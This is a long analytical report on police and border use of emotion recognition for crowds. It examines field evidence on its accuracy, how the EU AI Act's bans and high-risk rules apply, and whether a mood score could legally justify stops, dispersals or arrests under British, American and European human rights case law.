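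British police officers have mixed views of such technology, though the best interviews were about identification. In *Policing faces*, Urquhart and Miranda (2021) analysed interviews with 26 frontline officers from two forces, conducted in 2018 and 2019. Miranda explains in *Facial Recognition* that the interviews came from a project on body-worn cameras. The officers talked about live facial recognition, and the article's discussion of emotion recognition is Urquhart and Miranda's own, so the interviews don't show whether the officers supported or rejected emotion recognition.

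Most of the officers doubted that facial recognition worked well enough yet. A sergeant who had seen it in use called it "pretty terrible". Others thought it was too expensive, or unnecessary in a town where they already knew the regular offenders. Several worried about privacy. One constable imagined walking away from such a camera despite having done nothing wrong, and objected to scanning everyone: "morally I don't think that's right at all".

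The same officers were more hopeful about the future, particularly for large events. One wanted cameras at football turnstiles to keep violent fans out. This would rely on identity and past conduct, with no need to read moods. But it shows where demand for crowd software might come from if vendors could persuade officers that it worked.

Officers who run a trial may be easier to persuade. Urquhart and Miranda cite research on the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials, which found that trust in the system was high even though people knew it might have technical limits. The same research found that alerts sometimes went unanswered because no team was free to respond, and alerts about a crowd's mood would add to the demand on the same officers.

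### Streets, sounds and online posts

Few projects have tried to sense aggression across a whole public place. The best known is in Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. The city and its partners fitted it with cameras, wifi trackers and microphones intended to detect aggressive behaviour and alert the police. They also experimented with the street lighting to calm people down. The Guardian reported in 2018 that the lighting had failed to change people's mood and that the project planned to try the smell of oranges next.

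Releasing orange scent is a gentle response to a crowd's mood, and a false alarm would only waste some scent. Alerting the police is riskier, because shouting is normal in a street full of drinkers and a needless police presence can itself cause trouble. A useful evaluation would compare fights and injuries on similar nights with and without the alerts.

In 2019, the news organization ProPublica more directly tested an audio detector of this kind, which American schools and hospitals had bought to give early warning of violence. A drama student's piercing screams did not set it off, but another student's coughing did, as did a recording of a comedian with a harsh voice. The software responded to rough, strained sounds, which can come from anger or from a chest infection. These demonstrations can't establish an error rate, but they show that the detector produced both missed detections and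 false alarms.

In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that US Customs and Border Protection had bought Fivecast Onyx, software that collects social media posts and, according to the vendor, can detect "sentiment and emotion" in them. A promotional video showed charts of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time. The purchase doesn't show that border officers used this feature, or that it affected a decision about anyone. Posts differ from faces as evidence because people choose their words, but software can easily misread sarcasm, song lyrics and quotations.

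Some equipment sounds like emotion recognition but may not be. *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Delhi's police plan to buy AI-equipped riot vans and build a facial recognition network. Neither plan is evidence that the vans infer emotion, so the vans don't belong in the table.

### Counting people instead

Police can look for early signs of trouble in a crowd without inferring anyone's emotions. *Using AI to improve public safety at public events* (Kirchmaier, 2025) describes a trial by Greater Manchester Police and the London School of Economics at a match between Manchester United and Arsenal in March 2025. A drone filmed the crowd, and software from N-AI showed people as dots on a map for the commanders. A protest near the stadium before the match let them test the system live.

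The software helped identify surges and bottlenecks, including some caused by parked vehicles and police vans. A mood score for the crowd could not have shown a commander that police vans were in the way. Moving a van was also an obvious and harmless response, since it accused no one.

The evaluation was weak, however, because the partners judged their own trial and the article ends with a link to the vendor's website. Kirchmaier reports "100 per cent system reliability", which seems to mean that the system kept running. An assistant chief constable said the system's crowd estimates were much more accurate than those of specialist officers, but the article gives no independent count to compare them with. The article also says the system supplied density data in real time, but the same officer said it would do so "soon". The trial did not show that the system made anyone safer.

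The software used at the 2024 Paris Olympics had a more independent evaluation. French law allowed it to detect eight kinds of event in camera footage, including fires, abandoned objects, people on the ground, excessive density and unusual crowd movements. Emotion was not among them, and the law ruled out facial recognition. An evaluation committee whose report became public in early 2025 found that the software's performance varied a good deal. It was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas and vehicles going the wrong way, but less reliable on density and crowd movements, partly because it had trouble counting when there were too many people.

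Software that struggles to count people in a packed crowd is unlikely to read their faces well. Evaluators can check a density reading against the footage, but they can't check a label of "angry" that way.

Density monitoring can also become predictive. Kirchmaier expects N-AI's platform to predict crowd behaviour soon, using historical patterns as well as live data. If those patterns include disorder that heavy policing helped to cause, the platform would have the same problem as a mood alarm.

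### Whether it has prevented violence

None of the audits, tests and trials described here measured whether inferring a crowd's emotion prevented violence. The figure of 153 people apprehended at Yiwu measures police activity. The US airport study counted outcomes such as forged documents, and the Manchester trial looked at how well commanders could see the crowd.

Vendors would have good reason to publish a trial that showed fewer injuries, so it is mildly discouraging that none has. But a convincing trial would be very hard to run. Suppose that 1 per cent of protests turn violent and that the software, together with the police response to it, halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 protests with the software and 4,700 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. If they studied only high-risk events, and 10 per cent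 of those turned violent, they would need about 430 in each group.

No single police force handles thousands of comparable protests in a reasonable time. Football would be a better place to start, because clubs play every week and the police already know which fixtures tend to cause trouble. Researchers could randomly assign matches to the two groups and count injuries and thrown objects, which are more common than riots. They would also have to record what the police did at each match, since extra liaison officers might reduce violence whether or not an emotion score prompted the police to send them.

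## What the EU AI Act forbids, permits and leaves open

iBorderCtrl and the sensors in Stratumseind came before the European Union had a law written for AI. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) now bans a few uses of AI, attaches strict duties to others that it classes as high-risk, and makes users disclose some more. It does not ban police or border agencies from using emotion recognition on the public. It classes that use as high-risk, but the duties don't start until December 2027, and it is unclear whether they will cover every way of scoring a crowd's mood.

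*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the Act's bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data means personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission includes faces, gestures, voice, gait, heartbeat and typing rhythm. It notes that this definition is broader than the one in the EU's general data protection law, which covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. A camera can therefore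 collect biometric data about marchers even if the data cannot identify them.

The definition covers intentions as well as emotions, which matters for policing. Software that inferred from a man's walk that he was about to throw a bottle would qualify, even if its maker made no claim about his mood. A vendor whose software makes inferences from people's bodies can't avoid the definition by saying that it predicts conduct instead of reading feelings.

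Physical states such as pain and fatigue fall outside the definition, so a system that warns a driver who is nodding off does not count as emotion recognition. But the Commission does count software that measures employees' anxiety from their stress levels. The definition also excludes merely detecting obvious expressions, gestures and movements, and the Commission gives the example of counting how often a television presenter smiles. Its examples of emotion recognition include concluding that someone is happy, and inferring from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent.

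The line between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion is hard to apply to police tools. Suppose a company sells a program that counts frowns and raised fists, and leaves officers to conclude that the crowd is angry. The company could argue that its program detects only what anyone can see. The European Commission holds that frowns and gestures come within the definition once someone uses them to infer emotions or intentions, but it does not say whether an officer's own inference counts. The provider's intention matters, and sales material is evidence of it. A brochure promising early warning of hostile crowds would weaken the company's argument. Calling the output an "attitude" would also weaken it, because the Commission rejects that as a way round the ban on inferring emotions.

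### Where the ban applies

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include stadiums, open-air sites and vehicles, and to cover volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. The exceptions are narrow, and general monitoring of stress remains illegal. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft, and an employer who relies on it must also consider whether something less intrusive would work.

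The ban protects people only in their role as workers or students. A supermarket may not track its cashiers' emotions, but according to the Commission, the ban does not stop it from using cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, if it has sufficient safeguards and does not track employees. On this reading, a police line at a demonstration is also a workplace, so a force that used emotion inference software to find out which of its own officers were losing their temper would probably break the law unless it could show a strict safety need. The ban would not stop the force from using the same software on protesters.

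The ban is less clear when people protest where they work or study. A university that scored its students' anger during a sit-in would probably break it, since they are still its students. But if the police ran the software on the same sit-in, they could argue that they were dealing with the students as members of the public. It is similarly unclear how the ban applies to pickets outside a factory.

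### Why the ban leaves out police and borders

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not ban emotion recognition. It listed police and border tools for detecting a person's emotional state as high-risk, alongside polygraphs. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called in a joint opinion for a general ban with narrow exceptions, such as health. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a ban covering law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The Council, which represents national governments, had not included such a ban in its position. In the final talks that December, negotiators kept the ban for workplaces and education but dropped it for police and borders.

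Parliament based its case largely on the science, citing limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had applied the same three tests to facial expressions in 2019. Recital 44, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, keeps Parliament's wording and also warns of discrimination and intrusion into people's rights. The European Commission cites Barrett's review when it discusses the three shortcomings. ARTICLE 19 and other campaign groups had argued for a complete ban, partly on the grounds that safeguards can't fix a product whose basic premise is wrong.

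In announcing the deal, the Council gave the governments' general reason for loosening the rules on police, which was to preserve police's ability to use AI in their vital work. Supporters could add that a ban would exclude even a product that turned out to work, whereas high-risk rules let regulators reject bad products and approve good ones. This argument is fair for a technology with a sound basis and uneven quality, but weaker for one whose scientific basis the legislators themselves doubted.

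The scientific doubts about emotion inference apply equally to a camera over a public square and one in an office, so they can't explain why the Act bans it at work and in education but not in public spaces. The Act justifies the ban by the imbalance of power in those two settings. But a traveller facing a border guard, or a marcher facing a police cordon, usually has less power than an employee facing a manager. One argument for the distinction is that courts and police law already constrain officers, while managers act largely in private. Labour law weakens this argument because it also protects employees.

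### What police and border agencies must do instead

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emotion recognition where other law permits it. Separate entries cover polygraphs "or similar tools" used by police and by migration, asylum and border authorities. Without these entries, the maker of a lie detector could argue that the tool isn't emotion recognition because lying is neither an emotion nor an intention. The entries also cover tools that don't use biometric data.

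A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and declare how accurate it is. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. It requires training data to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the system's intended purpose. A provider might offer 80 per cent agreement with observer labels as proof of accuracy. A lenient regulator might accept that score, but a strict one could object that labels from strangers who watched a video are full of errors if the purpose is to learn what people feel. The Act does not specifically require the provider to compare the system's output with self-reports, or to show that crowds the system labels angry turn violent more often.

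The force that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has duties of its own:

- **Human oversight.** The European Commission explains that overseers need the competence, training and authority to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and stop using it. For systems that identify people, the Act normally also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for emotion recognition, even though mistakes there are harder to discover.
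- **Impact assessment.** Before first use, a public authority must set out how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm it could do to them and what will happen if that harm occurs. It sends the results to the regulator. This could be a useful discipline, because a force would have to write down whether an alarm leads to an extra patrol or a dispersal.
- **Registration.** Most high-risk systems in Annex III go into a public EU database. Police and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The entry also leaves out the summary of the impact assessment that other public authorities must supply.

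The Act also requires deployers of emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, except when the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. The Commission's 2021 proposal had applied that exception only to biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups such as age or ethnicity. The final text extends it to emotion recognition. Police can therefore scan a march to prevent violence without putting up a sign. The exception depends on the purpose, so it would not automatically cover a force that used the same software only to prevent a crush, or a border agency that used it to manage queues.

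Police have a reason to keep the scanning secret from the people being scanned, since anyone planning violence could control their expression if warned. But marchers who don't know about the software can't challenge its use, and journalists can't find it in the public database. Regulators with access to the database's closed section would have to do most of the scrutiny.

National security falls outside the Act. According to the European Commission, this exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who operates it, so it can also cover a private contractor working for an intelligence service. It does not cover ordinary policing, even when the aim is to prevent threats to public security, or the work of Frontex, the EU's border agency. A product sold for both policing and national security must comply with the Act, but an intelligence service may still use it without following the Act's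 rules.

The Court of Justice describes national security as protecting a state's essential functions from activities that could seriously destabilise the state, such as terrorism. Breaking windows at a march would hardly meet that description, but a government that regarded a mass protest as a threat to the constitution might claim that the protest did. Governments define their own security interests, though the Court has held that invoking national security does not by itself exempt them from EU law.

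### When the duties start

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The delay covers providers' duties and deployers' duties to ensure human oversight and carry out impact assessments.

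| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, predicting crime by profiling, and inferring political opinions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition and polygraphs | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

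Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Union has clarified that the exemption covers a type and model rather than individual units. A company that lawfully sells one crowd-emotion system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical ones, and police could use them for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Retraining the software on new footage might count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not set a threshold.

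In December 2026, a European police force can use emotion recognition on a street without meeting any of the AI Act's high-risk duties, and often without telling anyone. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that a system outside the Act's bans may still be illegal under other laws, such as those on data protection.

A force could also use the delay to find out whether the software works. The Act exempts laboratory research but not trials in real conditions, such as the European Commission's example of a town trying out facial recognition on volunteers during carnival. Outside special test schemes, the Act normally requires informed consent for trials of high-risk systems. Police can go without consent if asking for it would make the trial impossible, provided that the trial has no negative effect on the participants and the police delete the participants'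 data afterwards. Those conditions would suit a trial that hides the software's output from anyone who could act on it. But deleting the data would make it harder for other researchers to check the results.

### Predicting crimes and inferring political opinions

Two other bans could apply to police use of inferred emotions. One is Article 5(1)(d), which bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their behaviour.

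The ban probably applies if software predicts that a man in a crowd will attack someone based only on reading his face as furious. The definition of profiling seems wide enough to include anger, even if anger is a passing state and not a trait. The ban doesn't apply when the software supports a human assessment that already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" linked to a crime. An anger score would be unlikely to qualify as such a fact. In an example about tax fraud, the European Commission describes inferred, predictive information as "non-objective and hard to verify".

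The Commission gives one example involving a crowd that falls outside the ban. In it, AI identifies reasonably suspicious, dangerous behaviour suggesting that someone is about to commit a crime, and a person properly reviews the result before anyone acts. The example concerns what someone is doing, such as handing out bottles to throw. A vendor might cite it to defend a mood detector, but it would be weak support if the only "behaviour" detected was a scowl.

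The ban mostly does not cover predictions about whole crowds, because it concerns the risk that a person will offend. The Commission excludes predictions about places, such as maps of where burglaries are likely, and a forecast that the north side of a square will turn violent looks much like such a map. But the ban can become relevant if the software then uses the forecast to judge individuals. The Commission says that software is profiling a person when it combines their profile with the crime rate in their neighbourhood. Rating someone as dangerous merely for standing in an angry crowd is profiling in the same way. The ban also does not cover administrative offences, which in some countries may include breaches of the rules on demonstrations.

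Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise people individually, using their biometric data, to infer their political opinions, race, religion or certain other characteristics. Emotions can reveal opinions, so the ban should apply to a camera used to infer people's politics by recording which members of an audience look disgusted while a minister speaks. It should also rule out a European version of the system proposed for the Tibetan border.

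But the ban has large gaps. The European Commission says it does not apply if a system categorises a whole group without looking at individuals, so software could label an entire crowd hostile to the government. Clothes and accessories are not biometric data, so the ban presumably doesn't stop software from reading banners and badges. The Act also has an awkwardly worded exception for "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Commission reads this as allowing police to label and filter image collections they hold lawfully, for example to identify victims of child abuse, but a police force might read it more broadly, as permission to sort people by opinion.

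Denmark may opt out of parts of these two bans as they apply to police, because the bans rest partly on a section of the EU treaties from which Denmark is exempt.

### Whether a crowd's mood belongs to "natural persons"

The Act's definition of emotion recognition refers to the emotions of "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. It is unclear whether a system that assigns a single emotion label to a crowd of three thousand people is inferring the emotions of any of them.

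The European Commission addresses emotion inference about crowds only when discussing the workplace ban. It says that a crowd-control system analysing "the general noise and mood level at a given place" falls outside that ban because it does not infer the emotions of a particular person. A system that checks whether there are many angry faces does infer individuals' emotions.

How this applies to group-emotion software depends on the design:

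1. Some programs label each face and count the angry ones. On the Commission's reading, these are emotion recognition.
2. Others, such as Tarasov and Savchenko's, process everyone's face but label only the group, and never state what any one person feels. They could fall on either side.
3. A vision-language model can label the whole picture without isolating any faces. It has the best chance of escaping the definition.

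Protesters' lawyers could argue from the wording that the high-risk rules cover software that scores a crowd as a whole. The workplace ban refers to the emotions of "a natural person", but the definition that triggers the high-risk duties uses the plural. And when legislators wanted a rule to cover only individual treatment, they said so, as with the word "individually" in the ban on inferring political opinions. Lawyers for the police could answer that the plural is ordinary drafting, that the average of a crowd's feelings may be nobody's feeling, and that the Commission wants the ban and the definition to have a similar scope. The protesters' reading fits the purpose of the high-risk rules better, because a dispersal order affects everyone in the square whether or not the software scored them separately. However, the Commission's crowd example supports the police more directly.

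It is also unclear whether these systems use "biometric data", because the term covers only personal data, meaning data about an identifiable person. A provider could argue that nobody can be identified from a face 20 pixels high. That argument is weak if the police have sharper cameras nearby or can match the footage with other records. It is stronger if the system immediately reduces each frame to a few numbers and deletes the picture.

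A provider might also accept that its product is emotion recognition but deny that it is high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people. Under the European Union's 2026 changes, a provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning, and regulators can ask to see it. The exemption is not meant for systems that materially influence decisions, so it should not cover a crowd score that leads police to send two vans of officers to a march. It might cover a score used only in a statistical report.

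If the narrow reading prevails, developers will have a reason to discard results for individuals. That would give marchers some privacy, since the police would have no record of who looked angry. It would also make mistakes harder to find, because nobody could check which faces produced the label. The software would also move from a category with accuracy and oversight duties to one with hardly any, though the commander could use its output in the same way.

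The Commission could settle the matter in its guidelines on high-risk classification, though even the final version would not bind the courts. It published a draft in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### Five cases

The table applies the rules to five systems, assuming that none is for national security.

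| System | Emotion recognition under the Act? | Does the Act ban it? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-mood score from faces | Yes if it judges individual faces, otherwise unclear | No | Yes if it is emotion recognition |
| Crowd-mood score from density and sound | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Crowd-mood score from social media posts | Not if it uses only text | Not unless it predicts crimes by individuals from profiling alone | Yes if police use it to profile individuals in investigations |
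| Border lie detector | Probably | No | Yes, as a polygraph or similar tool |
| System watching stewards' emotions at work | Yes | Yes, with a narrow safety exception | Only if the exception applies |

Whether people must be told that a system is inferring their emotions from their faces depends on its purpose. Since August 2026, a concert promoter who uses face-based emotion recognition to see whether the audience is enjoying itself has had to tell them. Police who use the same product at a demonstration to prevent crime don't have to tell the marchers, even though the consequences can be more serious.

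Counting people per square metre doesn't reveal their emotions, and the overall noise level in a square can't be traced to anyone. But a voice is biometric data, so microphones that pick out voices are a different case. Products like the aggression detectors that ProPublica tested could well count as emotion recognition, though an alert that simply reported a loud noise would not.

The European Commission excludes emotions inferred from written text from the Act's emotion rules because text is not biometric data. A tool that charted anger in social media posts about a planned march would therefore fall outside those rules, unless it also analysed faces or voices in uploaded videos. Yet posts can expose a protester more than a blurred face does, because they often come with a name and state a political opinion outright. The Act's ban on inferring political opinions wouldn't cover text either,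 because it too requires biometric data. Protesters would have to rely mostly on data protection law.

The Act would allow a successor to iBorderCtrl, the border lie detector, if its provider met the duties for high-risk systems. Travellers would at least know that they were answering a computer-generated guard. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them, although other laws can restrict that right. But learning that the software reacted to a movement near the left eye wouldn't help an honest traveller prove it wrong.

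A stadium may not use the software to check which of its stewards are bored, anxious or angry with the fans, though the ban gives the fans no equivalent protection. It may monitor stewards' fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state. A camera aimed at the fans will inevitably film stewards too, and the European Commission accepts this if the system's main purpose is not to assess staff. The stadium must then take steps to avoid screening stewards and make sure that they don't suffer for what the software infers. For example, it could program the system to ignore anyone in a steward's vest.

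## Whether an emotion score can justify a stop, a dispersal or an arrest

The AI Act regulates the software but doesn't give police the power to act on its output. Officers need a separate power to stop someone, clear a square or make an arrest, and a court can examine whether they met the conditions of that power. The rules differ between countries, but they generally concern whom the police suspect, how soon they expect violence and whether a milder measure would have worked. A rating of "negative" for a crowd of three thousand doesn't establish any of these things, though it could contribute to some decisions about a whole area. None of the cases below was decided on emotion recognition, so they apply to a mood score only by analogy.

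### Suspicion about a particular person

American police may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion of a crime, a lower standard than the probable cause they need for an arrest. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court required officers to point to "specific and articulable facts" that justify the stop. A Cleveland detective had watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times altogether. Nothing they did was illegal, but the detective could explain to a court why those particular men seemed to be planning a robbery.

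An officer who stops a woman because software rated her march "negative" has no reason specific to her. She may be the calmest person there. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a bar and its bartender for drugs also searched the customers. The Court held that being near a suspect doesn't by itself give police probable cause to search someone. The marcher has an even stronger case, because a crowd score doesn't identify any suspect for her to be near.

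Software that scores individual faces avoids this problem, but police must still suspect the person of a crime, and being angry at a demonstration isn't one. In the earlier illustration, only 11 per cent of the people scowling were angry, and the share about to attack someone would be smaller still. American courts don't exclude apparent emotion as evidence, and police lawyers could cite *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), in which the Court treated "nervous, evasive behavior" as relevant to reasonable suspicion. But the man in that case was in an area known for drug dealing, and officers watched him run away when he saw them.

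An alert about one face resembles an anonymous tip. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers found him and the gun, but the Supreme Court ruled the search illegal because the officers had no reason to think the tip was reliable about the crime, even though it identified the right person. Software could likewise lead officers to the man it flagged without being reliable about whether he is dangerous, and finding a knife on him wouldn't make the search legal.

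Officers rarely rely on a single reason. If the man is also carrying a hammer towards the barriers, that could justify a stop without any score. But if software first marks a man as angry, an officer may then look for something else to write down, such as a clenched fist, and the court may never hear about the software.

### How soon the violence must be coming

British police have a common-law power to prevent a breach of the peace, which roughly means violence or the threat of it. The leading case on how early they can use it against protesters is *R (on the application of Laporte) v. Chief Constable of Gloucestershire* (2006), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

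In March 2003, about 120 people travelled from London on three coaches to protest against the Iraq war at an air base in Gloucestershire. Police stopped them less than five kilometres by road from the base. They found face masks, three crash helmets, five home-made shields and a safety flare, and recognised eight members of an anarchist group that had attended an earlier protest where people forced open the base's main gate. The passengers also included a legal observer and a 76-year-old peace campaigner. The commander let three speakers continue and sent almost everyone else back to London under escort. Police motorcyclists kept the coaches from stopping, even for toilet breaks.

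The commander had written in the log that morning that no breach of the peace was imminent. He later accepted that he might have turned back peaceful protesters, because he couldn't be certain who had brought the equipment or who intended to use it.

Two lower courts ruled that the police were entitled to stop the coaches from going on, but not to force the passengers back to London. The Court of Appeal reasoned that waiting until the coaches reached the base might have provoked the disturbance the police feared. The House of Lords ruled against the police on both points. According to the British Institute of Human Rights, the decision to turn the coaches back was neither lawful nor proportionate because there was no imminent threat to the peace.

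A commander relying on a mood score would have much weaker evidence than the Gloucestershire police, who lost despite having intelligence reports, physical equipment and recognised activists with a history. Police lawyers could reply that a live score concerns people already in the square, whereas the coaches were still some distance from the base. That difference is real, but the violence itself has to be close, and a crowd can stay angry all afternoon and then go home. To prove imminence from a score, the police would need to show that violence tends to follow such a score within minutes.

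The Court of Appeal said that the more distant the danger, the more restrained police should usually be, because they will have time to do more later. A product sold as early warning might raise an alarm two hours before a riot. That would help a commander plan and move officers, but dispersing anyone that early would be harder to justify.

### Dispersing everyone at once

A developer could object that all this concerns individuals, while police sometimes have power over an entire assembly. If an order applies to everyone, it may not seem to matter that the score doesn't identify anyone.

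The law in England and Wales gives this objection some support. Under section 14 of the Public Order Act 1986, a senior officer may impose conditions on an assembly, such as a finishing time, if the officer reasonably believes that it may result in serious public disorder. "May" is a low threshold, and a mood score could be one of several reasons for the belief. But the belief must be reasonable, so a judge would want to know how often such scores had been right. The dispersal power in section 35 of a 2014 law on antisocial behaviour lets officers order people to leave an area for up to 48 hours, but it depends on whether each person's own behaviour has contributed, or is likely to contribute, to harassment or disorder.

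American constitutional law is less favourable to the developer. California's Supreme Court held in *In re Brown* (1973) that police may treat an assembly as unlawful only if it is violent or poses a clear and present danger of imminent violence. Anger alone does not meet that test. In *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949), the US Supreme Court said that free speech may serve its purpose best when it "stirs people to anger". A camera that correctly detected an audience's fury might therefore be detecting only that a speech had its intended effect.

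The most detailed international guidance is General Comment 37, which the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 2020 to explain the right of peaceful assembly. The committee's comments carry considerable authority but don't bind states as a treaty does. General Comment 37 presumes that assemblies are peaceful and says that isolated violence by some participants should not be attributed to the others. Pushing and shoving alone don't count as violence. Police may disperse a crowd only in exceptional cases, such as when the assembly as a whole is no longer peaceful, or when there is "clear evidence of an imminent threat of serious violence" that they can't reasonably handle with narrower measures.

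The committee gives targeted arrests as an example of a narrower measure. So before clearing the square, the commander has to consider whether removing a few people would be enough. A crowd score can't help with that because it doesn't show who those people are.

The developer's best example is probably section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, which the Gloucestershire police used to search the coaches. An inspector who reasonably believes that serious violence may take place in an area can authorise officers, usually for up to 24 hours, to search anyone there for weapons without suspecting them of anything. The UK Supreme Court upheld the power in 2015. A mood score could contribute to the inspector's belief, but that belief has to be about serious violence, not hostility.

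Courts have also accepted some measures that restrict innocent people. In *Austin v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered a police cordon that had held a crowd at London's Oxford Circus for about seven hours. It found that the cordon did not deprive people of their liberty, because the police had no milder way to avert a real risk of serious injury or damage. The ruling rested on dangerous conditions at the scene, and an English court had already said in the same litigation that police may restrict innocent people like this only in extreme and exceptional circumstances.

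### Necessity, proportionality and *Glukhin v. Russia*

The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts also apply, protects private life, expression and peaceful assembly. A government may restrict these rights if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". To show that a restriction is necessary and not merely useful, the authorities must demonstrate a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the restriction proportionate to the aim.

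Software that can't predict violence would fail this test before a court weighed safety against freedom, because a measure that doesn't serve its aim can't be necessary for it. If the software predicted violence moderately well, the court would still have to compare it with milder methods, such as sending liaison officers to talk to people.

The closest precedent on protest and facial analysis is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a protest banner. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him at a station a week later. Glukhin said they told him that the underground's facial recognition cameras had found him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for not notifying the authorities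 of his protest. Even a one-person protest required notice, the court held, if it used a "quickly (de)assembled object" such as the cardboard figure.

In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the Strasbourg court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It called facial recognition highly intrusive and held that using it to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting. It also required detailed rules and strong safeguards, particularly for live use. Cocito (2024) emphasises that the court did not ban the technology.

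Russia correctly identified Glukhin as the man who had carried the figure, so better accuracy would not have saved the government, and it might not save emotion recognition either. A police force could still distinguish its own case, because Glukhin endangered nobody and preventing a riot is a much weightier aim. A program that discards every face and keeps only a group score also intrudes less than one that finds a man and leads police to him. But marchers can't see which program a camera is running, so they may be just as reluctant to attend.

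The judgment also quotes a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which advises that authorities should generally not record people at assemblies. Exceptions require concrete indications that serious crimes are taking place, or reason to suspect that they are imminent. Under this standard, a mood alarm can't justify switching the system on, because the cameras must already be scanning the crowd to produce the alarm. The police would first need other evidence of danger, which might be enough to act on without the score.

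Discrimination is a further obstacle. In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. A force buying group-emotion software would have the same duty, but the main published systems come without error rates by demographic group.

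### Whether a feeling counts as a thought

Some critics of emotion recognition rely on freedom of thought because human rights treaties allow no limits on it, whereas they allow some on privacy. Governments can restrict the expression of a belief to protect public safety, but not the inner freedom to hold it. If emotion recognition violated that inner freedom, the police couldn't defend its use as necessary.

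Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued in a 2021 report that freedom of thought includes not having to disclose one's thoughts and not being punished for them. A camera system that infers a marcher's fury at the government could threaten both protections, because it may reveal something she didn't want to disclose and police may treat her worse because of it.

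Feelings and thoughts can be hard to separate, since being angry at a minister usually involves believing that the minister has done something wrong. This weakens the objection that a feeling isn't a thought. A label of "negative" reveals much less, because it doesn't show what anyone is negative about.

People read each other's faces all the time, which makes it hard to argue that inferring emotion violates freedom of thought. Few people would say an officer violates it by noticing a scowl, and marchers who shout have chosen to show their anger. Software can observe far more people than an officer can, and it may differ in kind when it measures something people can't control, such as their pulse. But it is unclear at what point observation becomes a violation.

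Given the evidence that emotion inference is inaccurate, the argument from freedom of thought seems fairly weak against scanning and much stronger against arrest. Software that can't tell what people feel doesn't expose their thoughts, but a man held overnight because a program wrongly labelled him furious has still lost his liberty for a supposed state of mind. Criminal courts do examine what defendants intended, but normally alongside something they did, and an arrest based only on an emotion score would involve no such act.

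Protesters' lawyers would probably do better to start with the rights to privacy and assembly. Those rights allow exceptions, but a court can apply them without first deciding what a thought is.

### What the British government plans

The British Home Office consulted on police use of facial recognition and "similar technologies" from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It asked whether a new legal framework should apply to technology that infers information about people, "such as their emotions or actions".

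That question was not well designed to measure opinion of emotion recognition. It combined emotions with actions, so someone who supported software that detects a collapsed person but opposed mood detection could say so only in the comments. A "yes" could also mean either that police should be allowed to use the technology under rules or that the rules should forbid it.

The Home Office suggested that a violent assault or significant criminal damage filmed at a protest might be serious enough to justify facial recognition. It also raised the possibility of using such technologies before a protest if that helped keep the event safe for the majority. The second idea would suit vendors of mood software better, because it doesn't depend on a crime that has already happened.

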